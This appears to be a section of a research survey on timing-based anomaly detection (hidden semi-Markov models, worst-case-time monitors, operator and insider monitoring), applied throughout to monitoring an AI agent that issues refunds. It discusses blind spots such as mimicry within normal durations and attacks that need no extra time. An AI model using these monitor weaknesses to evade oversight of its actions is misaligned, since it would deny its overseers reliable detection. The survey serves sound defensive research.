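Most of the field lacks the kind of comparison available here for the file and mail servers. During the attacks, the share of samples with normal timing fell by 9 to 11 percentage points, while the share of unknown runs barely changed, falling slightly on the file server.

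The order-only method may have done badly partly because of how Jones and Li scored it. They counted unknown runs as a share of the total, whereas Warrender and colleagues looked for clusters within 20 consecutive runs. A short burst of strange calls would stand out in a small window but almost disappear in an average over a whole session. Jones and Li attribute the poor results to the attacks making no abnormal system calls. That would make either scoring method fail, but they did not test the windowed one.

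The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate. It has no fixed threshold, only the rule that the share of normal timing should be much lower than in the baseline. The baseline figure comes from the same data that produced the limits, so a new normal session would probably score a little worse. The search engine was the only program with a reported result for such a session. Its share fell from 95.0% to 93.5% in one version of the test and rose from 90.1% to 91.3% in another. Changes of one or two points are thus normal for that program, and the drops of 9 to 20 points in the other three look meaningful. But one program is too few to establish how often a normal session would drop by 9 points.

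The nature of the attacks explains much of the result. In the file server, the injected code tried to decrypt the system's passwords, and in the proxy it ran a simple but intensive calculation. Both take processor time between system calls, which is what the monitor measures. The monitor missed the attack on the search engine, which used a flaw that lets any visitor read files on the server and needed no extra computation. The swapped bank account in the refund example would be just as hard to detect.

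A coarse clock can remove the timing information that such a monitor needs. Xu and Shelton (2010), in *Intrusion Detection using Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*, modelled system calls and network traffic in continuous time, without dividing it into slots. In their system-call logs, all the calls within one tick of the clock had the same time stamp, so the data showed long silences between bursts of calls whose order was known but whose spacing was not. Xu and Shelton found a way to train the model on these bursts, but no method can recover intervals that the log didn't record. An agent harness that records time only to the second would cause the same problem for tool calls that take a few milliseconds.

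Their model of network traffic uses only the timing of packets and connections. They report good results compared with other methods in detecting worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. But each variable in the model stays in its state for an exponentially distributed time, the continuous equivalent of the geometric distribution. The model can therefore learn that a machine sends packets faster than usual, and its hidden variables can represent busy and quiet periods, but it does not give each state a typical duration as an HSMM does.

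### Hidden semi-Markov models of visitors and connections

Attackers can disable a website by flooding it with requests from many machines. If every request asks for a real page, a filter that examines requests one at a time finds nothing wrong. The timing might still reveal the attack, since people take time to read a page before they follow a link.

*DoS and DDoS Mitigation Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) describes an HSMM of web browsing that Xie and Yu built to detect such floods. The model learns from normal visitors as they type addresses, follow links and read pages. It then calculates the average entropy of each new series of requests, which measures how surprising the series is under the model, and compares it with the average for normal visitors. The detection rate was as high as 98%, but the description gives no false-alarm rate and no comparison with an ordinary HMM.

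Without that comparison, the 98% may have little to do with durations. An average entropy of this kind is the negative average log-likelihood, which depends on both what visitors request and how long they stay on each page, and the requests can easily outweigh the durations. A flood of requests for pages in a strange order would score badly even if the model had no duration distributions. To isolate the effect of timing, one would have to keep the same requests in the same order and change only the gaps between them.

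KhaingShweWutyi and Mie Mie Su Thwin, in *Effective Anomaly Detection Using Hidden-Semi Markov Model*, also use average entropy. They argue that HMMs raise too many false alarms because they assume exponential durations, which may not suit computer logs. They tested on NSL-KDD, a set of network connections each described by 41 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gave the best accuracy. It classifies each connection separately, without modelling states or the time between connections. The result shows that an HSMM is not automatically the best choice for security data, but it doesn't show that durations are useless, because a random forest learns from labelled attacks and an anomaly detector does not.

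Timing can also be an observation in an HSMM. *Detecting Application-Layer Attacks Based on Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2014) uses the keywords of a network protocol and the intervals between them. This is practical for agents because a monitor can observe the interval between two tool calls directly, even when it has to guess whether the agent spent it planning or waiting. The paper reports high accuracy and few false positives for several attacks, but these results again reflect keywords and timing together.

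### Devices with predictable timing

Timing should be most useful in machines whose normal timing hardly varies. The computer that steers a drone or controls a car's brakes has to finish each task before a deadline. Engineers therefore work out the worst-case execution time of its code, the longest that a section can take to run on that processor. A monitor can use this figure as a limit instead of learning a baseline from past sessions.

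In *Time-based intrusion detection in cyber-physical systems*, Zimmer, Bhat and colleagues (2010) proposed three ways to use timing to detect intrusions in computers that control physical equipment. In the first, the program times short stretches of its own code, such as the return from a function, where a buffer overflow often takes control. In the second, the program reports to the operating system at set points, and the system checks that each report arrives in time. In the third, the operating system interrupts the program at regular intervals and checks whether it could legitimately be at its current instruction after running for that long.

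In *T-SYS*, McDonald and Mueller developed the idea of set points further. Their software divides a program into regions and puts a checkpoint at the start of each. At each checkpoint, the program starts a timer set to the worst-case time to the next one. The timer restarts with a new limit if the program gets there in time, and otherwise raises an alarm. The operating system pauses the timer whenever it interrupts the program to run something else, so time spent waiting for the processor does not count.

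Suppose there are two normal paths from one checkpoint to the next, one taking 10 milliseconds and the other 25. The timer has to allow 25 milliseconds, so when the program takes the shorter path, an attacker can run foreign code for nearly 15 milliseconds without setting off an alarm. McDonald and Mueller call this gap a window of vulnerability and let the engineer choose its maximum size.

A smaller window slows the task more. A drone's navigation task took 614 microseconds without protection. With a maximum window of 500 microseconds it took 685, or 12% longer, and with a maximum of 100 microseconds it took 1,162, or 89% longer. Special hardware could remove this slowdown. Bellec and Rokicki (2020) designed a hardware monitor that is guaranteed to detect any attack that pushes a region of code past its worst-case time.

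The guarantee covers only attacks that take too long. A monitor based on worst-case times never reacts to a task that finishes early, so it would miss an attack that skips a safety check. An attacker can also split the foreign code into pieces that each fit into a window, though McDonald and Mueller point out that this is difficult because the window's size changes between runs.

Worst-case times can also be much longer than actual times. *Project Part 3* (Zimmer, 2009), a university project report, compared the two on a simulated processor. At one point, a signal-processing program had run for 20,000 cycles, while the calculated limit was 327,145. An attacker could have used the remaining 307,000 or so cycles, about 3 milliseconds at the simulated speed, without exceeding the limit. A program that counts numbers in a table came closer to its limit, with 144,860 cycles against 230,370.

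A worst-case limit can also cause false alarms, because the calculation can be wrong. In one of Zimmer's samples, the signal-processing program had run for 260,000 cycles at a point where its calculated worst case was 143,109. He also reports timing anomalies, not caused by any attack, at the ends of loops, and suspects an error in how the simulated processor predicted the next instruction. McDonald and Mueller assume that any overrun is an attack.

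When its limits were tight, Zimmer's monitor stopped three simulated attacks within 869 to 1,690 cycles, or 9 to 17 microseconds. None of these attacks returned control to the original program. The simulations show how quickly such a monitor can react, but they don't measure how often it would catch a real attacker.

An AI agent has few states with a comparable limit. A harness can set hard upper bounds, such as a 30-second timeout on a tool or a cap on the tokens the model writes while planning. But these are usually far above normal use, like the limit of 327,145 cycles for a program that had used 20,000. A learned distribution of durations would be more sensitive, but it would also raise false alarms, which a valid worst-case limit avoids.

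The same reasoning applies to networks inside machines. Mittal and Mueller's *T-Pack* measures how long each packet takes to travel between two control systems, because an attacker who reroutes or alters packets usually delays them. In cars, many parts send messages at fixed intervals. If a wheel sensor reports every 10 milliseconds and an attacker inserts a false report between two real ones, the monitor will find two intervals that are too short. But an attacker who silences the sensor and sends false reports at the same pace leaves the intervals unchanged.

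### Industrial plants

Physical processes in a factory or waterworks take time, such as a valve opening or the water level in a tank rising. Kabasele Ndonda notes that research on protecting industrial plants deals mostly with attacks on their computers and much less with attacks on the physical process. Someone who has taken over the control room can send valid commands, so the physical response may be the best evidence that something is wrong.

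*Time Constant* (2024) uses as a fingerprint how a device and the process behave in the moments after a command, since this differs from one valve or pump to another. To avoid detection, an attacker who replays old sensor readings, or an insider who sends false commands, has to reproduce that particular device's response. The researchers tested the method on data from a real water-treatment plant built for research, and in real time while the plant was running. They could distinguish individual devices and states of the process.

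This works because physics fixes the normal duration, within limits. Nothing similar fixes how long an agent spends reading or planning. A tool that always runs the same job on the same hardware would be closer to the physical case.

*Real-time Intrusion Detection of Cyber Physical Systems* combines timed automata with Bayesian networks, which model how sensors and valves depend on each other, and applies them to data from a water-treatment plant. The combination helps locate the sensor or valve that caused an alarm. As is common, several kinds of evidence contribute to one alarm, which makes it hard to judge how much timing adds.

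*Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) reports a test that seems to isolate persistence, meaning how long something stays wrong. The detector has rules about a plant, such as that flow should increase when a valve opens, and measures how badly the plant breaks them at each moment. One version reacted only to the current violation. Another had a memory, which kept the highest score from the last 30 time steps and recorded how long each violation had lasted. On data from an industrial control system, the version without memory detected no attacks, while the version with memory detected 66%.

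Judging from the equations, this difference may come from the memory prolonging short violations, not from it recognising long ones. The highest score of the last 30 steps can cross the threshold only if the score at one of those steps has crossed it, so the version without memory should have reacted at that step. But the detector also discards alarms that last less than five to eight steps. If both versions used this filter, a one-step violation would have been discarded without the memory and kept with it, because the memory stretches it to about 30 steps.

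Kampourakis and colleagues also compared the detector with two standard methods that learn from normal data. An isolation forest flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, and an autoencoder flags points that a neural network reconstructs poorly. The first data set comes from the industrial control system and the second from a water distribution network.

| Data | Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
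|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial system | Rules with memory | 57% | 20 |
| Industrial system | Isolation forest | 98% | 328 |
| Industrial system | Autoencoder | 100% | 723 |
| Water network | Rules with memory | 60% | 21 |
| Water network | Isolation forest | 100% | 127 |
| Water network | Autoencoder | 60% | 2 |

The paper reports 4 false alarms for its own method on the industrial data, but this is a mean over five files. The table uses the total, 20, because the paper describes the other methods' numbers as totals. The 57% is also a mean over files, which is why it differs from the 66% above. The rules still raised far fewer false alarms than the other methods on these data, but they missed over 40% of the attacks. On the water network, the autoencoder detected the same share of attacks as the rules with a tenth of the false alarms.

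Waiting for a violation to persist also delays the alarm. On the industrial data, the alarm came an average of 77 steps after an attack started, and 149 steps in the slowest file. That delay may be acceptable for a tank that fills over several hours. But an agent can issue a refund in two seconds, so an alarm that requires a long violation will often come after the damage is done.

### Why many reported rates are weak evidence

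KhaingShweWutyi and Mie Mie Su Thwin note that papers on anomaly detection report detection rates of 98% with 1% false alarms, yet few commercial products use the technique. Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero, in *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis*, also observe that anomaly detection systems perform worse in the field than on well-known data sets.

The best-known data come from 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded normal activity and staged attacks for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Much of the normal activity was simulated, so the time between a user's actions partly reflects the simulation's settings, and a model that learns these intervals perfectly can still be wrong about real people.

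The data also contain few distinct attacks. Maggi and colleagues count 25 buffer overflows against four programs in the part they used. Even a monitor that detected all 25 could have a true detection rate as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent, which they are not. Radosavac and Baras (2003), in *Detection and Classification of Network Intrusions using Hidden Markov Models*, describe the attacks on four programs as nearly identical, so a monitor that detects one will probably detect the others.

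Radosavac and Baras report very few false alarms for HMMs trained on attacks. But a rule they set by hand decided which sequences were abnormal, by flagging any system call with an unusually large argument or the unexpected start of a command shell. The HMMs only sorted the flagged sequences into types of attack, so the result supports them less than it seems to. Similarly, when a paper combines an HSMM with other rules, readers can credit durations for detections that the other rules made.

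Repeating an experiment on the DARPA data does not always give the same result. When Maggi and colleagues reran an earlier detector that checks the arguments of system calls, they got 2 false positives each for a file server and a remote-login program, where its developers had reported 14 and 17. For three other programs, they got one or two where the developers had reported none. Differences this large could easily hide a benefit from adding timing or be mistaken for one.

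KDD'99, a collection of connection records derived from the 1998 data, has many duplicates. If a flood produces 90,000 of 100,000 attack records, a detector that recognises only the flood detects 90% of them. NSL-KDD removes the duplicates and selects records partly by how difficult they are to classify. KhaingShweWutyi and Mie Mie Su Thwin acknowledge that NSL-KDD keeps some of the flaws John McHugh described in his 2000 critique of the DARPA data, and that it may not represent real networks well.

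Removing or selecting records to fix a dataset creates a new problem for an HSMM, because the model learns from consecutive events and these changes break the sequence. For example, deleting 50 identical connections between two others makes those two appear consecutive, and makes a long stay in one state look short. A random forest is unaffected because it treats each record separately.

Tuning can make results look better than they are. Warrender and colleagues chose their thresholds after they had the test results, and they call their comparisons suggestive, not tests of statistical significance. Jones and Li write that intrusions are easy to detect after "experimentally adjusting the parameters", and recommend different settings for each program. Tuning this way is risky because they reported one attack per program. If a useless monitor has a 10% chance of flagging an attack by luck, and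 someone tries 20 settings with independent results, there is an 88% chance that at least one setting flags it.

A better method is to set the threshold on normal data alone, before running the monitor on any attack. Kampourakis and colleagues did this, aiming for false alarms in 0.5% of normal windows. They still varied a few other settings slightly between data sets, such as the minimum length of an alarm.

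Few of the attackers in these studies were trying to hide. In the DARPA data, Radosavac and Baras found an attack on a program called "eject" that ran from a file named "ejectexploit". None of the attacks used the old trick of disguising commands by replacing some of the letters with wildcards. The attackers had even less reason to disguise their timing, since hardly anyone was monitoring it. Detection rates could be much lower against mimicry, in which an attacker deliberately stays within normal durations.

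### When timing makes a difference

Online payments provide the clearest example of timing separated from other evidence. In *A Renewal Model of Intrusion*, Tolpin (2017) considers a thief who uses a stolen account while the owner is still using it. Each payment may look legitimate, but the thief's payments fall between the owner's and disrupt their usual timing.

Suppose the owner pays for something every seven days, and the thief adds a payment on day 10. The payments then fall on days 0, 7, 10, 14 and 21, with gaps of 7, 3, 4 and 7 days. Without the payment on day 10, all the gaps are seven days. Tolpin's method compares the possible ways of dividing the payments between owner and thief, and calculates how likely each payment is to be the thief's. It requires a model of the owner's timing but no assumptions about the thief's.

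He tested it on 1,000 excerpts from anonymised payment logs, each containing 50 payments. On the measure used in the Sock Shop tests, where guessing scores 50%, the intervals alone scored 69.1%, compared with 58.4% for the amounts alone. Using both raised the score to 73.3%.

These scores are still low. To catch about 70% of the logs with an intrusion, the method had to flag about 30% of all logs, which is far too many for an automatic alarm if intrusions are rare. The anonymisation rescaled every log to the same length, which may have made the task harder. Because every log also had the same number of payments, a monitor could not tell whether an account had suddenly become busier, so the 69.1% reflects only the pattern of the gaps.

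Tolpin also simulated accounts with different degrees of regularity. When the gaps were more regular than an exponential distribution, the method scored between 60% and about 90%. When they were exponential, it could not distinguish logs with an intrusion from those without. Exponential gaps, like geometric dwell times, have no regular pattern for an extra payment to disrupt, so the payment can be detected only through the increase in the total number. The test for geometric durations can therefore show in advance whether the pattern of a state's timing is worth monitoring.

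Regularity also explains why the results from computers and payments differ so much. Jones and Li could set a limit 8% above the average for some system calls. For turns in Claude Code, the limit that only one normal turn in a thousand exceeded was about sixty times the median. An attack that doubled the usual time spent in a state would exceed the first limit but fall far below the second. However, calls to a single tool may be much more regular in length than whole turns.

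Timing also helped most when the attack had to spend extra time in a state the monitor was measuring, as decrypting passwords did but reading a file through a flaw in the search engine did not. In an agent, secretly searching through hundreds of customer records is more like decrypting passwords, and changing an account number is more like reading the file.

In the refund example, the payment tool is the state most similar to the systems where timing worked. It runs the same code for every refund, and the harness can record precisely when it starts and stops. Reading files is more like the print program, because the time it takes depends on how much there is to read. Waiting for approval has no counterpart in the most precise of these monitors. Jones and Li leave out the time a program spends asleep, and McDonald and Mueller pause the timer when the operating system interrupts a task, because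 little can be learned about the program from either delay. When an agent waits for an employee, the delay reflects the employee's behaviour, so evidence about it has to come from studies of people.

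## Can dwell times reveal that a human operator is behaving abnormally?

An employee who approves refunds does a small version of human supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process and a person gives it instructions from time to time, as in air traffic control or a nuclear power plant. Researchers have fitted HSMMs and similar models to the behaviour of airline pilots and people controlling unmanned vehicles. The models capture the usual pace of the work, but few of the experiments include an operator who is careless, malicious or an impostor, so it remains unclear how often a dwell-time alarm would catch one.

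### Operators of unmanned vehicles

*Predictive models of human supervisory control behavioral patterns using hidden semi-Markov models* (Boussemart and Cummings, 2011) models people who each controlled a team of unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles in a simulator. High-altitude aircraft marked possible targets. The operator sent a lower-flying aircraft or an underwater vehicle to each target, then panned and zoomed its camera to find a particular object. The operator also had to steer vehicles around danger zones that appeared on the map during the session.

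The data came from an earlier experiment and consisted of 49 traces, each from a ten-minute session. Together, the traces contained 3,420 actions, about one every eight seconds. Boussemart and Cummings sorted the actions by vehicle and operation, such as moving a waypoint for an underwater vehicle, which gave 19 kinds of event. They divided time into half-second steps because two actions sometimes fell within the same second. This produced 54,368 steps, most of which contained no action.

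The training algorithm found the states without labels. Boussemart and Cummings compared models with two to ten states and chose the five-state model, in which each state's dwell times follow a normal distribution. Three states correspond to planning, one for each type of vehicle. The other two correspond to searching camera images from the lower-flying aircraft and from the underwater vehicles. Planning lasted 8.03 seconds on average and searching lasted 25.43 seconds.

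A 25-second stay is ordinary during a search but about three times the average during planning. An alarm that measured only the time since the last click would treat both stays the same way.

The order of states was also informative. After searching with a lower-flying aircraft, operators next planned for that type of aircraft 79% of the time. Planning for these aircraft led straight to a search 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the underwater vehicles, which are slower to reach their targets.

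### Scoring the next action and its timing

To measure how well the model predicts an operator, Boussemart and Cummings used an accuracy score from Huang (2009), in *Developing an Abstraction Layer for the Visualization of HSMM-Based Predictive Decision Support*. Each action earns points for quality and for timing. Quality depends on where the action stood in the model's ranking of likely next actions, with 50 points for first place, 10 for fifth and none for anything lower. Timing depends on how far the dwell time was from the predicted mean. It earns 50 points within one standard deviation, 27.2 between one and two, and none beyond three. The score is

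50 + average of [α × quality + (1 − α) × timing]

over the last ten actions, where α sets the weight of quality relative to timing. The published formula omits the 50, but the published range of 50 to 100 requires it. Boussemart and Cummings describe a score of 50 as no better than chance. For quality it is actually worse than chance, since ranking the 19 kinds of event at random would score about 58.

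The refund agent's reading stays average 8 seconds with a standard deviation of 2. Under this score, a 9-second read would get all 50 timing points, an 11-second read would get 27.2, and reads of 15 and 41 seconds would both get none. With equal weight on quality and timing, the 41-second read would lower the score by at most 2.5 points, because it is one of ten actions in the average. The score therefore suits a supervisor who wants to know whether an operator has been working unusually for a while, but a single long stay would barely change it.

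With all the weight on timing, the chosen HSMM scored 97.3. If dwell times followed the model's own normal distributions, the average score would be only about 92. A score of 97.3 requires at least 88% of dwell times to be within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The fitted distributions were probably too wide, perhaps because a few very long stays stretched them. A monitor with such wide distributions would give normal operators high scores but miss many unusual stays. When Boussemart and Cummings gave full points only to dwell times within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean, the timing score fell to about 78.

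When the score counted only predictions of the next action, the HSMM did slightly worse than the best ordinary HMM, which had eight states (79.5 against 83.0). The paper elsewhere reports 78.3 for the same HSMM on this measure, so small differences should be read with caution, but HMMs did better at most model sizes. Boussemart and Cummings recommend the HMM when timing doesn't matter. Their HMM was trained on the order of actions alone, so it could not predict when the next action would come.

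Neither model was tested on detecting bad operators, because all 49 traces came from ordinary participants doing their best. The study therefore has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Predicting normal behaviour well helps detection only if bad behaviour is harder to predict. Someone who had stolen an operator's password but knew the job might plan for 8 seconds and search for 25, like everyone else.

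Boussemart and Cummings also had no formal way to choose an alarm threshold, and they expected the best threshold to vary between operators and situations. They advised supervisors to look for a run of low scores rather than a single low score. A threshold could be set using only normal sessions, as Kampourakis and colleagues did in their industrial-plant study. But 49 sessions are too few to estimate the score that only 1% of normal sessions would fall below.

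### How much data the durations need

An HMM with five states and 19 kinds of event has 125 parameters by Boussemart and Cummings' formula. The longest task lasted 45 seconds, or 90 steps, so giving each state a free-form duration distribution adds 450 parameters, while giving each a normal distribution adds only 10.

The 54,368 steps include only 3,420 actions, with the rest recording silence, so they provide less data for fitting 575 parameters than their number suggests. There are even fewer stays. If operators only alternated between planning and searching, the recordings would contain about 1,600 stays, or fewer than four for each free-form duration parameter. Halving the step length would double the number of duration parameters without adding any stays.

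The comparison of models reflects this shortage. Boussemart and Cummings scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter. Every free-form HSMM scored worse than every HSMM with normal durations, whatever the number of states. Mixtures of two or three normal curves per state also tended to score worse than a single curve.

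An employee's approvals would be even scarcer than these stays. Someone who approves 20 refunds a day would produce 1,000 waits in ten five-day weeks, but only about ten of them would fall in the fastest 1%, where a limit for careless approvals might lie. If the shop changes its approval screen in the meantime, the earlier waits may no longer be a good guide. Pooling waits from several employees gives more data, but may make a fast worker look careless or hide a slow impostor.

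In his doctoral thesis, *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior*, Boussemart (2011) notes that the participants had far less practice than real experts, whose habits form slowly. Ten-minute laboratory sessions cannot show how experts' dwell times would differ. Expert dwell times might be more regular, which would make a monitor more sensitive, or they might vary more if experts handle a wider range of situations.

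Boussemart also applied both kinds of model to teams of three and five operators. HMMs predicted the next action more robustly. HSMMs predicted timing accurately, but this was less useful than for single operators because dwell times in the team data varied much less. His method merges the whole team's actions into one stream and measures the time between them. If one operator gets stuck on a search while two colleagues keep clicking, the stream looks normal. A separate baseline for each person would avoid this, but each baseline would have less training data.

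These models depend on operators acting often. Boussemart and Cummings warn that their approach does not suit people who mostly watch, such as a nuclear plant operator who may not touch a control for long periods. Boussemart suggests monitoring such jobs would require other data, such as eye tracking. Refund approval is similar, since each wait ends in a single click. A 50-second wait might be 50 seconds of careful reading, or 48 seconds of talking to a colleague and a two-second glance at the screen.

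### Giving supervisors a display

In *The design of a HSMM-based operator state monitoring display*, Castonia tested whether an HSMM could help someone supervise several operators. Participants monitored three operators of the vehicle simulator and decided when to intervene. They saw either the operators' screens alone or the screens with an HSMM-based display for each operator.

In the display Boussemart describes, one graph shows how often the operator has been acting, and another shows the current accuracy score and a forecast of it, with a grey area for uncertainty. A timeline shows how well the model predicted the operator in the past. The display raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold, and the supervisor can press a button to intervene.

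When alerts came one at a time, Castonia found that the display improved decision accuracy, sped up responses and reduced incorrect interventions. When several alerts came at once, it still reduced incorrect interventions but did not affect accuracy or total response time. Performance on a secondary task gave no sign that the display increased mental workload. In *The Design of a HSMM-Based Operator State Modeling Display*, Castonia, Boussemart and Cummings (2010) call their results preliminary.

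The experiment supports giving supervisors alerts, but it doesn't show that the alerts should come from an HSMM. Participants without the display had no automatic alerts, so a much simpler alarm might have helped just as much. Testing whether modelling durations helps would require giving one group alerts from an HSMM and another group alerts from an HMM, with the same screen layout.

There is some evidence that a simple timer can have a similar effect. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an interface for people who supervise automated vehicles remotely. It shows how long a vehicle has been stationary and gives a visual alert after 10 seconds. When the researchers removed the alert in some trials, they expected operators to miss necessary interventions, but operators became more likely to intervene. The alert applies a fixed limit to the vehicle's dwell time and needs no model of the operator.

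In both experiments, alerts were associated with fewer interventions of some kind. This is good if the interventions were unnecessary, but it could also mean that people relax when no alert appears. Boussemart suggests that a reluctance to intervene without an alert may explain the weaker results when several alerts came at once. In a shop, this reluctance would make a missed detection more harmful. If an employee approves a friend's false claim at a normal pace, a manager who could have checked the claim may not do so because no alert appeared.

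Some of Castonia's participants also had trouble understanding the display, especially the graphs of model accuracy and confidence. An accuracy score of 70 shows that something is unusual but not what it is. An alert based on a single dwell time could be clearer. For example, it could show that an approval took 3 seconds when the employee normally takes 20 to 90.

Forecasting also made the system slow. Huang's software predicted an operator's actions up to three minutes ahead, and was designed to monitor ten operators with a delay of at most half a second. It could handle only four when the delay had to stay below a fifth of a second. Computers are faster now, and a monitor that only scores stays as they happen doesn't need the forecasts.

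### Pilots and real flights

Aviation offers larger data sets and some real anomalies. *Detection of precursors to aviation safety incidents due to human factors* (2013) fitted HSMMs to pilots' actions to find behaviour that might precede an incident. The HSMMs compared favourably with many existing detectors on synthetic data and flight simulator recordings. This study is closer to detecting abnormal operators than Boussemart and Cummings' study, but its synthetic anomalies may be unrealistic if the assumptions used to generate them are wrong.

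Melnyk, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) later studied real flights in *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems*. They used an airline's records of landings at one airport by aircraft of the same type. Each record starts when the aircraft descends below 10,000 feet and gives the settings of 18 switches, such as the autopilot, and 31 sensor readings, such as airspeed, for every second.

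Their model has two layers of states. The first layer is the current combination of switch settings, which is visible in the data. Each combination has its own Poisson distribution of dwell times. The second layer is the phase of flight, such as a steady descent, which is hidden and has five possible values. In each phase, the model predicts the next second's sensor readings from the current ones.

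Each second, the model predicts the phase of flight, then corrects this prediction when the new data arrive. The alarm scores these corrections rather than the dwell times themselves. Its anomaly score measures how much the corrections vary in size over the flight, so it is high for a flight with a few sudden, large corrections.

Melnyk and colleagues compared this method with four others. One used the same model but scored the likelihood of the data. A second used only the switches and their dwell times, and a third used only the sensors. The fourth, MKAD, compares flights by the order of their switch changes and by their sensor readings, and flags those that differ most from the rest.

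One test mixed 100 normal flights with 10 that included a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away to try again. The full model detected these best, with MKAD close behind, while the methods that used only switches or only sensors missed many. The full model also did best in another test, which had 10 flights in which an automatic throttle switch turned off for two to five seconds during the descent.

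The switch-only method did poorly in this throttle test, which is surprising because a model of dwell times should detect a very short stay in an unusual setting. The same method was the best at finding unusual switch changes in synthetic data, but the synthetic flights followed the model's assumptions, and real flights may not. The Poisson distribution is one possible cause, as it was with the Milan pollution data. If normal stays vary more than this distribution allows, many of them will look improbable, and the abnormally short ones will not stand out.

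The largest test used 20,000 unlabelled flights, of which 61 contained a go-around. Experts examined the 100 flights that each method ranked most anomalous. The last column assumes that the experts counted each flight once.

| Method | Go-arounds in the top 100 | Flights with any identified anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 19 | 49 |
| MKAD | 17 | 38 |
| Sensors only | 3 | 17 |

A random choice of 100 flights would contain about 0.3 go-arounds, so 19 is far better than chance, but still less than a third of the 61. About half of the full model's top 100 flights had none of the anomalies the experts listed.

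The most useful result for dwell-time monitoring is that the full model, which represents durations explicitly, was worse than MKAD at finding long abnormal stays. The full model found changes that lasted a few seconds. MKAD found longer ones, including flights in which the pilot switched off the flight director for over two minutes, even though it gives guidance throughout the approach. The full model's score reacts to sudden changes from one second to the next, so once the flight director has been off for a few seconds, another second with it off does not count as unusual. Melnyk and colleagues planned to extend their method to long anomalies. A simpler solution might be to add the tail test described earlier, which scores each dwell time separately.

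The study does not show how much modelling durations helped, because it did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one that used geometric dwell times. It also does not distinguish abnormal pilot behaviour from other causes, since a strange sequence of switches can result from a distracted pilot, bad weather or a faulty instrument.

Melnyk and colleagues also tested how anomalies in the training data affect the method, using synthetic flights. The method scored about 90% on the ranking measure used in the Sock Shop tests when 5% of the flights were anomalous, and about 70% when 15% were. Once half were anomalous, the model began to classify the normal flights as the anomalous ones. An employer who builds a baseline from unchecked records faces the same risk, because a bad habit that most employees share will look normal.

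### Malicious insiders

*A New Take on Detecting Insider Threats*, by Rashid, Agrafiotis and Nurse, uses ordinary HMMs to look for malicious insiders, meaning people who misuse their legitimate access to an organisation's systems. The HMMs model the order of each employee's actions. The data set simulates 1,000 employees over about 18 months. Unlike the vehicle study's data, it includes misbehaviour, with 70 of the employees carrying out one of three kinds of attack.

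A separate model for each employee learns from their first five weeks of actions, such as logging on, sending an email, visiting a website and plugging in a removable drive. It then calculates the probability of each new week's sequence of actions, flags the week if the probability is too low, and updates itself with that week's data. In one case, an employee who normally browsed the web and sent a few emails started logging on at night, copying files to a removable drive and uploading data to WikiLeaks. The model gave the week this happened by far the lowest probability.

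At its best, the method detected 85% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 20%. It classifies each employee's week, so that rate would mean about 200 false alarms a week among 1,000 employees. On the ranking measure used for the flights, it scored 83%. This score depends heavily on a setting called inertia, which controls how much of the old model is kept at each update. With high inertia the score was 53.5%, barely better than guessing. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that they could choose a good value because they knew who the insiders were, and that an organisation would not know this.

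The best setting kept only 5% of the old model at each round of training, so the baseline consists mostly of recent behaviour. A second week of theft may look normal because the baseline already includes the first.

Time plays a very small part in this method. Rashid and colleagues use the time stamps to put actions in order, then discard them. Their larger set of 16 event types does distinguish working hours from evenings and weekends for logging on and connecting a drive, but it performed about as well as the simple set of 7, which has no time information. They suggest that the synthetic data may explain this. Neither set records how long a user stayed logged on.

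A dwell-time model could detect some thefts that leave the order of events unchanged. Suppose an employee often plugs in a drive, copies a presentation and removes the drive two minutes later. One day she copies a single archive of the whole customer database, and the drive stays connected for 40 minutes. The log contains the same three events in the same order, so an HMM that models only the order would not flag them. An HSMM with a state for "drive connected" would give the 40-minute stay a very low probability.

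The same model would probably miss an insider who copies a few sensitive files each week for months, because both the order and the durations could stay normal. Rashid and colleagues also expect to miss this case.

Dwell times are also hard to model for rare actions. An employee who uses a drive twice a week provides only ten examples in the five weeks of training, which is too few to show whether a 40-minute stay happens once a month or once in a career. Pooling data from employees with similar jobs would help. Rashid and colleagues suggest this for contractors, who may leave before they have a baseline of their own.

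These synthetic data would be a poor test of a dwell-time model because their timing comes partly from the simulation, as it does in the DARPA recordings. A better test would compare an HMM with an HSMM on the same real activity logs, containing a few staged thefts.

### Emergencies that look like misconduct

Boussemart and Cummings give the example of an operator who must handle several system failures at once. If the training data contain no such event, the accuracy score will probably be low even when the operator does everything right. Huang likewise says that the models in general can detect a different pattern of behaviour but not whether it is good or bad.

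Go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, were the most common anomaly in the full model's top 100, yet they are often the safest choice when something is on the runway. A pilot who continued a dangerous landing at the usual pace might get a lower anomaly score than one who went around. Airlines have good reason to examine go-arounds, since each may point to a hazard, but treating them as pilot errors would discourage a manoeuvre that prevents accidents.

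Rashid and colleagues mention more ordinary cases, such as a sudden deadline or co-workers organising a surprise birthday party. They stress that flagging an employee as a threat can have severe consequences for that person, so a human analyst should first examine what happened.

Something similar could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the kettle because its handle breaks, and 60 customers write in on the same morning. The employee knows from the recall notice that each claim is valid, so she approves the refunds in about three seconds each. One customer has burned his hand, and she spends ten minutes on his case. Almost every wait that morning is far from her baseline. The three-second approvals look like those of a careless employee or a script using her password.

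To tell the two explanations apart, the monitor needs estimates of how likely three-second approvals are during a recall and how likely they are when someone has stolen the account. If they are equally likely in both cases, the dwell time cannot help to choose between them. More data on normal mornings would not provide these estimates. It would only confirm that three-second approvals are unusual.

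Other evidence can distinguish a product recall from a stolen password. The recall notice has a date to compare with the start of the change in dwell times, and the claims all concern one product. If every employee at the desk speeds up at the same time, a shared cause is more likely than several stolen passwords. A supervisor could check these things in a minute, provided the alert shows which state was unusual and when the change began.

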